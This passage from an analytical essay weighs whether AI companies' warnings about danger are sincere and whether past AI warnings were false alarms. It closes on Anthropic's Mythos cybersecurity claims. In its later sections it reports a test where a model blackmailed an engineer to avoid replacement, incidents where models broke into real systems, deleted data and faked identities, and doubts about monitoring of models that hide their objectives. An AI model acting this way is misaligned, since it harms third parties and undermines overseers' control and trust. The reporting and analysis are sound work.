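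The record for 2026 is less clear. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share offering. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to slow down, and the public filing followed in October. The warnings grew louder as the sale approached, as we would expect if they were marketing. But evidence of danger was accumulating at the same time. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a wave of incidents in which models acted against their makers' intentions, and says that these, along with faster progress, persuaded a number of researchers and executives that development should slow soon. The timing therefore can't show whether the sale or the incidents prompted the warnings.

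### Why some companies keep quiet

Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek have not made human extinction part of their public message. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has spent years ridiculing people who worry about it. Defenders of the warnings argue that if frightening people were such good marketing, these companies would do it too.

One reason some AI companies may not use warnings of danger as marketing is that a brand works by being different. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, and a second company making the same claim would gain less from it. The warnings would also embarrass some companies. Meta made its name in AI with open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it would be awkward for Meta to say that such systems might end civilisation.

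These answers are good enough that the silence of Meta and the others is only weak evidence for the sincerity hypothesis. But anyone who accepts them also has to narrow the marketing hypothesis, from the claim that talk of danger sells AI in general to the claim that it sells the AI of companies with a certain kind of product and reputation.

### Employees, and people who left

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, all of them at companies building frontier models. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) put the number at 1,273 two days later. The signatories asked the American government to support an international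 effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one.

An Anthropic employee risked little by signing, because the chief executive had signed too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that other senior executives also signed. The statement put the burden on governments, so nobody who signed had to stop work on anything. It is fair evidence that many people in the industry worry, but we can learn little from it about how much they would give up because of that worry.

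Le360 names Meta, xAI and Mistral among the employers. If some engineers at Meta and Mistral share the worry, their companies' silence doesn't mean that nobody there believes in the danger. Managers decide what a company talks about, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic may publicise their researchers' worries for commercial reasons even if every one of those researchers is sincere. This is the critics' best reply to evidence about employees, because they can accept all of that evidence and still question the companies' motives.

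Daniel Kokotajlo risked more. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, knowing that he might lose shares worth more than a million dollars. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares, so he didn't have to give his up, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. His refusal is very hard to read as promotion for OpenAI. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, so a sceptic could say that he gained a public career. But it would have been strange to risk that much money for one if he thought the danger was imaginary.

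Academics who warn about AI without owning any shares have given up less, but they have less to gain from a company's sales. Critics can fairly say that these academics have grants, book contracts and reputations to think of, but a professor can also get those by mocking the fear.

All these witnesses can vouch only for themselves. An AI company that talks about danger attracts recruits who already believe the danger is real, so we would expect to find believers on its staff even if the person who approves its press releases did not believe it. Jacob Coxon, for example, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had joined because of its reputation on safety.

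### What Anthropic says it gave up

In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its warnings. Amodei answered with a list of actions that he called good for safety and very costly commercially (the exchange is reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular. It had also put strict filters on questions about biology, delayed Mythos, backed export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, and recently given 5 percent of its stock to a fund for public benefit.

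Of these, the filters reveal the most about the companies' motives. A customer who asks an innocent question about a virus and gets a refusal is annoyed and may go elsewhere, and few people choose a chatbot because it refuses more often. A firm that wanted only publicity could have announced weaker filters with the same fanfare, since hardly anyone outside the firm would know the difference.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also put its business at risk. The company refused to give the military permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, as Nolan recounts, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided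 appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that the fight could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases however the case ended. The company made a real sacrifice, but it did so for a principle about what governments may do with AI, which someone could hold firmly while dismissing the risk of extinction.

Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law, and the remark "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and conceded that the company could have handled the bill and the remark better. Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices, though he thinks that in several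 cases other considerations forced the company to act.

Neither man put figures on his list, so one can't be subtracted from the other. People also disagree about what the second list shows. Amodei argues for a "race to the top", in which a careful company has to be at the frontier to raise the standards of the others. On that view, a sincerely worried company would buy computers. He may be right, but a company that cared only about winning would buy the same things, so it is nearly impossible to refute Anthropic's sincerity by looking at what it buys.

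### Pauses, delays and a dropped promise

Promises to stop are more informative, because stopping is what a company in a race least wants to do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it must take as its models grow more powerful. Earlier versions committed the company to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

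In CSET's terms, Anthropic had tied its hands, but the promise was a costly signal only if breaking it would hurt the company. Anthropic's reputation did suffer somewhat. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

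Investors did not appear to mind, as the stock rose 17 percent on its first day. Some of them may have preferred a company that had not promised to stop its own growth. If so, Anthropic risked less by making the old promise than it seemed to at the time, which makes the promise weaker evidence of its motives. Readers of the next such promise have reason to ask who would punish the company for breaking it.

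Dropping the promise doesn't prove that Anthropic never meant it, since a worried company could conclude that stopping alone would only let someone less careful take the lead. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it first published the policy, and it made the promise anyway. The difference by 2026 was that it had more to lose by keeping the promise.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The eleven-day pause was expensive, and it shows that the company took this failure of containment seriously. But OpenAI had a fault to fix, and a chemical plant would also shut down after a leak, whether its owners cared about their neighbours or only feared lawsuits. The pause is therefore much weaker evidence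 about whether Altman believes AI could cause human extinction.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's own delay. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Smaller research would continue. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

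In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The figure is a fair reason to doubt that the delay makes anyone much safer, but it doesn't measure sincerity, because a company can sacrifice a great deal for something that turns out to achieve very little.

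To judge motive we need to know what the delay cost, and nobody has published that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. But customers kept paying for the existing models during the delay, so the company lost only what the next model would have earned by arriving six weeks sooner. The pause on releases could cost more because it keeps new models off the market and has no fixed end.

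Suspicious readers will be bothered that Anthropic announced the sacrifice after it had sold the shares. That could mean that it waited until it had the money, or that it made the decision late in November. Sceptics can also point to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

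### What Anthropic told investors

In September, before Anthropic's filing was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would handle "we might cause the end of civilization" as a risk factor. Some observers thought the answer would test the company's honesty. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that doing so helped set it apart from competitors. Statements in a prospectus, by contrast, are legal representations to prospective investors, and the company can be liable if they are false.

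That liability falls mostly on companies that leave risks out. If a disaster struck that the filing had not mentioned, shareholders would have grounds to sue, but hardly anyone sues a company for having been too gloomy. Lawyers therefore include every danger they can think of. The mention of extinction shows that the company's advisers thought it unwise to leave out, but it doesn't show that the executives expect it.

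The filing's wording is more revealing. In it, according to Nolan, the company acknowledges that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". It warns that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Mills reports that the company also concedes that the models' abilities could "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop and apply safety measures.

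These are grave admissions, but the company's public statements go further. Amodei's September warning about a takeover of the internet included a date, and Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The filing and the essays do not contradict each other, because the word "could" in a risk factor is accurate whether the probability is 25 percent or one in a million, but they would alarm an investor to very different degrees. The filing also tends to describe disasters as business problems. In a passage quoted by Ortutay, it lists the consequences of models outrunning the safety measures as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

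Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, says that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. This counts against the idea that companies use fear to attract investors. In a document written for investors, Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The founders did link danger to power in their letter, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", but this is mild compared with the essays.

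The difference between the essays and the filing is awkward for Anthropic too. Either the essays are more alarming than the company's considered view, or the filing is less alarming than that view. Readers are left with two different accounts of how worried the company is, even if, as a defender could say, each was written for its own purpose and lawyers make everything sound bland.

Anthropic's business plan makes the conflict sharper. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. It also indicated that it would not slow frontier AI development by itself, although a month later it delayed a training run. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), based on a draft of the filing, reports that the company admitted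 that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and stressed the need to keep releasing models.

Anthropic can't easily blame shareholders for its future choices. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company generally has the power to elect most of the board. This structure doesn't require Anthropic to give up money for safety, but it allows the people who give the warnings to do so.

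Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public. Securities law requires only the prospectus for investors, so the law is more to blame for the gap than Anthropic is. Because the filing is written for investors, it is a poor place to look for the company's full opinion about humanity's prospects.

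### Who checks the reassurance

AI companies also publish reassurances, which need checking as much as their warnings do. In August 2026 Anthropic issued a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend while doing important work) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

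METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

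METR found that Anthropic had reached a reassuring conclusion on inadequate grounds. This differs from the usual criticism that AI companies exaggerate danger for publicity. If Anthropic were doing that, its outside reviewers would be saying that the danger was overstated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

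METR's independence has limits. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions. The evaluators had much better access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider inquiry that accompanied the November review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Either a worried company or a merely competitive one could reasonably want that, and readers can't inspect the redacted evidence to judge between these motives.

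Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it, and that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away.

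Even a weak check can uncover problems, however. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth in August because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR. The first search had missed some of the relevant records. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

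Cotra points out that companies do not make claims about risk in a form that others can cleanly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because it has learned to pass them. Even an inspector with full access to a company's systems would therefore have to rely on judgment.

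### Mixed motives

Some of Anthropic's disclosures are hard to explain as boasting. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists matters covered in the August document, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These make the company look careless rather than making its product look powerful. But admitting mistakes can also win trust, which is worth money to a company that sells itself as the careful one.

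The calculation about the delayed model shows why this keeps happening. When a company delays, outsiders learn that *D*, the value it places on avoiding the danger, is greater than *L* minus *P*, the cost of the delay after subtracting the value of the publicity. When it doesn't delay, they learn that *D* is less than that. They never see *D* itself. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore sets a lower limit on *D*, which is low if the delay cost little. Its refusal to promise more sets an upper limit, which may be many billions. The range between them is wide, and *D* doesn't distinguish concern for humanity from fear of being sued.

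A company's conduct also doesn't show why it publicised one worry and kept quiet about another. Companies make that decision in meetings and drafts, where a sincere researcher and a marketing manager may want the same sentence for different reasons. Historians can say what the cigarette companies intended in the 1950s largely because later lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their internal papers. Nobody has yet obtained comparable papers showing how AI companies choose their warnings.

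## Whether earlier AI warnings were false alarms

Whatever AI companies' motives were, outsiders can check whether the warnings came true.

### A rule for scoring warnings

To assess a warning, we need to know who gave it, what they said, how likely they thought the harm was and by when, and what has happened since. A warning was a false alarm if its deadline has passed and the danger was never there. It came true if the harm happened roughly as the speaker described, and it is unresolved if its deadline hasn't passed. If nobody can say what would count as evidence against it, it is too vague to assess.

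Forecasters often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 90 percent chance to a disaster that never came scores 0.81, someone who gave it 10 percent scores 0.01, and someone who gave it no chance scores 0. The last two scores are almost the same, so one quiet decade does little to separate people who saw a one-in-ten danger from people who saw none. We would need many forecasts from each group to tell them apart, and most AI warnings don't come with a probability.

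### The preparedness paradox

A warning is harder to score when people act on it, as they did with the Y2K bug. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. People feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999.

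Programmers spent more than a decade fixing the Y2K bug before 2000. Governments spent billions, a United Nations centre tracked each country's readiness, and the United States and Russia worked together so that a glitch in their early warning systems wouldn't start a nuclear war. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

The Y2K bug was real, since programmers found it in the code, but nobody could observe how much damage it would have done without the repairs. The best evidence comes from places that did less. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea prepared late yet had few serious failures. The usual reply is that such countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made elsewhere. I think both points have some merit. The repairs probably prevented a lot of trouble, and the predictions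 of planes falling out of the sky were probably exaggerated.

Anyone who uses Y2K to defend a failed warning has to show that somebody took the precaution and that it could have worked.

### GPT-2 and the flood of machine-written text

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it listed four possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords). It gave no probability or date for any of them. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure it was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway.

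OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 didn't call the model "too dangerous to release", though many people remember it that way. According to The Next Web, the story "immediately became about the decision to withhold the full model", and few outlets just covered the research. The press phrase has some basis, since OpenAI withheld the model because of what people might do with it, but it makes a tentative precaution sound like a firm conclusion. Three of the seven people OpenAI credited for the announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, so critics who find the warnings of 2026 familiar are hearing from some of the same people.

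OpenAI then released the model in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. A version about three times as large followed in May, and one with 774 million parameters in August. At that point OpenAI planned to release the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version led it to reconsider. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

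By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, though this wasn't evidence that anyone had tried. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but said this was too unreliable to use by itself.

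The preparedness paradox is a weak defense of OpenAI's warning. If the delay had been preventing widespread abuse, that abuse should have appeared after November 2019, when anyone could download the model, but no well-known wave of it did. A defender could say that the nine months gave people time to prepare, and MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI thought the staged release worth repeating. Still, the warning about GPT-2 itself, though hesitant, looks like a false alarm.

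OpenAI had also warned about "systems like GPT-2", and that broader warning has proved much more accurate. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that more than half of spam emails in April 2025 were AI-generated. It also reports signs of AI in 14 percent of "business email compromise" attacks, in which criminals typically pose as a boss or a supplier. However, attackers were mostly using AI to fix their spelling and grammar, and their tactics had hardly changed. OpenAI was right that spammers would adopt the technology, but these figures don't show how much extra harm they have done with it.

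The fear about fake news also came true. By March 2026 NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms", sites that publish large amounts of machine-written news without saying so. That was more than double the number a year earlier. NewsGuard linked 358 of the sites to a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers. Another content farm falsely claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and Russian state media spread the story. NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers, and the spam researchers worked with Barracuda, a security company, so some of the people measuring these harms also sell protection from them.

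Estimates of how much of the web AI has written vary with what people count. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran English-language pages through a single detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages in every language, used two detectors and corrected for their errors. The marketing agency Graphite looked only at new articles, blog posts and lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

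| Who counted | What they counted | Share with AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those published after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Graphite, in Axios | New articles, blog posts and lists, to May 2026 | Near 50% |

Most of this AI-written text probably isn't malicious. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected sites, which include those of small businesses and local clubs, and on 11.6 percent of pages from the most connected sites. When a small business uses a chatbot to write its home page, readers don't become less informed about politics.

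The same counts can test a forecast that did give a number and a date. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). That was false, at least for text, although Europol was right to expect a large increase. Europol wasn't selling AI products, so a warning about AI can be exaggerated without a sales motive.

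### The letters of 2023

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the open letter of March 2023, is harder to judge because its most alarming sentences are questions. It asks whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", automate away all the jobs, or risk losing control of civilisation, but it doesn't say how likely any of this is or when it might happen.

The signatories wanted a six-month pause so that AI companies and outside experts could write shared safety rules. Companies instead went on to train models more powerful than GPT-4, and civilisation has survived. The signatories can't appeal to the preparedness paradox, in which a successful precaution makes the warning look false, because the pause never happened.

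"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, didn't predict a catastrophe within those six months. It asked developers to show that powerful systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" before building them. A passenger who refuses to board until a mechanic has checked the engine isn't predicting a crash, and a safe flight doesn't prove that the check was unnecessary. The request might still have been bad policy, if the delay would have done more harm than the risk justified, but that wouldn't make it a failed forecast.

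The letter's urgency is fairer to criticize. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signatories answered, "That point is now." Serazio recalls the letter to show how closely it resembles the alarm of 2026, despite hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in between. Someone who was told in 2023 that the decision couldn't wait, and hears the same thing in 2026, can reasonably ask what harm the delay did.

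The extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 is too vague to score as right or wrong, because the signatories only put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. The absence of a nuclear war since then does not prove that they were wrong to worry about one. Because the statement is about priorities, people can dispute it only by arguing about the size of the risk.

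Some later warnings do have dates. Jacob Coxon wrote in September 2026 that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet covers the period up to September 2027. Neither period has ended, and both warnings concern only what "could" happen.

### Laws for models that turned out to be harmless

The accusers have better evidence in some proposed laws. Regulators often want a simple way to identify models that might be dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how they can use training computation, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, as a stand-in for risk. The European Union's AI Act and an American executive order both did this.

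Some safety groups wanted to start much lower than either. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety suggested to an American government agency that "powerful AI systems" could include any model trained with 10²³ operations, roughly the figure for GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model that came out in July 2023, was well over that line. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so:

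6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

That is more than eight times the suggested threshold. Critics say the rules would have effectively banned the release of Llama 2's files, which people have used for more than three years without a catastrophe.

Supporters of such thresholds answer that they meant to set them well below the level of real danger, so that governments could act in time. A rule can be reasonable without being a forecast, just as a speed limit outside a school makes sense even though not every driver who breaks it will hit a child. But setting a limit still implies that the risk justifies slowing down, and at 10²³ operations it apparently didn't. At least one safety advocate also forecast that Llama 2 was more likely to do over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. The forecast had no deadline, but nobody has shown damage on anything like that scale.

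### A search for failed predictions

In late 2024 another AI safety advocate, tired of hearing that the movement had cried wolf, asked people on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved wrong. Nobody provided one. People instead complained about low computation thresholds, about GPT-2, and about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster. The closest reply said that StopAI, a protest group, had once claimed on its website that any model above 10²³ operations risked causing sudden extinction, and had later removed the claim. The advocate couldn't confirm this but didn't find it surprising.

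The search is weak evidence that there were no such predictions. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the advocate's followers mostly agreed with the advocate. The standard was also high, since it excluded exaggerated warnings that weren't specific. The forecast about Llama 2 comes close to meeting it, so a wider search would probably find more. Still, the accusers who prompted the search hadn't cited any failed predictions, which is odd if there are as many as they suggest.

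The investor Sarah Guo had said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world, so the advocate also looked at older scares. Victorian doctors did worry that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and some speculated in medical journals about hidden cases. But nobody seems to have thought that trains would end humanity. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly rejected that fear of extinction, whereas many AI experts are themselves warning about AI.

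This is a better reply to Guo's claim than to the general worry about false alarms, because the doctors who wrote about railway madness were credible experts and they were wrong. The method was also casual. For electricity, the advocate relied on web searches and a long conversation with Claude, whose maker has an interest in the question.

### The accusers' best case

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, put the accusation well at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in December 2024, when he said that people were starting to discount the warnings because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". He was describing how audiences react, which could be true even if no single forecast had failed. But if safety advocates call for a halt before each new generation of models, and each turns out to be survivable, they have been wrong about something, even if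 they never gave a date.

An undated warning also protects the speaker from being proved wrong. Someone who says every year that the next model might be fatal can respond to a quiet year by moving the danger to the next one. Undated reassurance is hard to test too, because no particular year can prove that AI will never threaten humanity. But people who give warnings usually want something expensive done about them, so it is fair to hold them to a higher standard.

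They could meet this demand by saying in advance what would change their minds. The advocate who searched Twitter did so, conceding that it would be fair to say the movement had cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years, by about the start of 2035. Geoffrey Hinton forecast in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043. Those are long waits, and both dates concern only what AI will be able to do. If such a system arrived on time and behaved well, the fear would be wrong even though the forecast was right.

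Advocates can also predict smaller events that should happen first if they are right. Anthropic's April 2026 warning about software flaws was one such prediction, as were warnings that models would act against their makers' intentions.

### Models that act against their makers' intentions

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. Anthropic disclosed that it had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting replacement. Sceptics could fairly object that a model that writes a threat in a staged test may never do anything similar in real use. As a warning, the test had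 no deadline or probability, but it suggested watching for models that do harm in real systems to achieve their goals.

In 2026 several models harmed real systems while being tested. The four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts all happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

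- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading its users' data and deleting records.
- An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
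- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon the task.

At first Anthropic treated the incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

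These incidents confirm the general warning that models may do real damage while pursuing a task. They also show how poorly a developer can predict its own models' behaviour, as the pause letter had said. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behaviour, but its tests before release did not reveal how serious the problem was, so this case is closer to a missed danger than a false alarm.

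The incidents don't bear out the more dramatic warnings. The models kept to their assigned exercise, worked alone and didn't try to hide what they had done, and their instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Another incident that July was worse in one respect, because it involved deceiving people outside the test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities to submit malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

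Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, though not well. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always said first that they thought the situation was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one. None of the four incidents that Anthropic examined involved a model trying to save itself from replacement, so the specific fear raised by the blackmail test remains unresolved.

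## Claude Mythos: a warning followed to its outcome

Anthropic's April 2026 warning about software flaws is the best-documented case so far of an AI company's warning being put to the test. Outsiders could check the ability it described, and within five months anyone could download a model with similar skills, so people could see what followed.

To judge the warning, we need to separate finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. A vulnerability is a weakness in a program, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of it. An attacker needs both, but a defender can fix a vulnerability without an exploit. A model that only finds vulnerabilities may therefore help defenders more than attackers, but one that also builds exploits is much more dangerous if attackers can use it.

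### What Anthropic claimed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. It predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Anthropic did not say when the capabilities would spread or how likely severe fallout was.

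Anthropic's researchers published the technical details the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which called the model "a watershed moment for security". In one experiment, they asked models to build exploits from known flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

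They expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers could use it to fix flaws before shipping a program, but said the transition "may be tumultuous".

Outsiders could not check most of the flaws, because developers had repaired less than 1 percent of them and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic therefore published digital fingerprints of documents containing some of its secret findings. Changing a document changes its fingerprint, so Anthropic couldn't invent the evidence later. It promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. It also hired security contractors to review the model's reports before sending them out. In 89 percent of 198 reports, the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model.

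The announcement was less careful than the technical post. One of its three showcase examples was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues wrote that this flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit, but the announcement left that out.

### What the company stood to gain and lose

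Anthropic said it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

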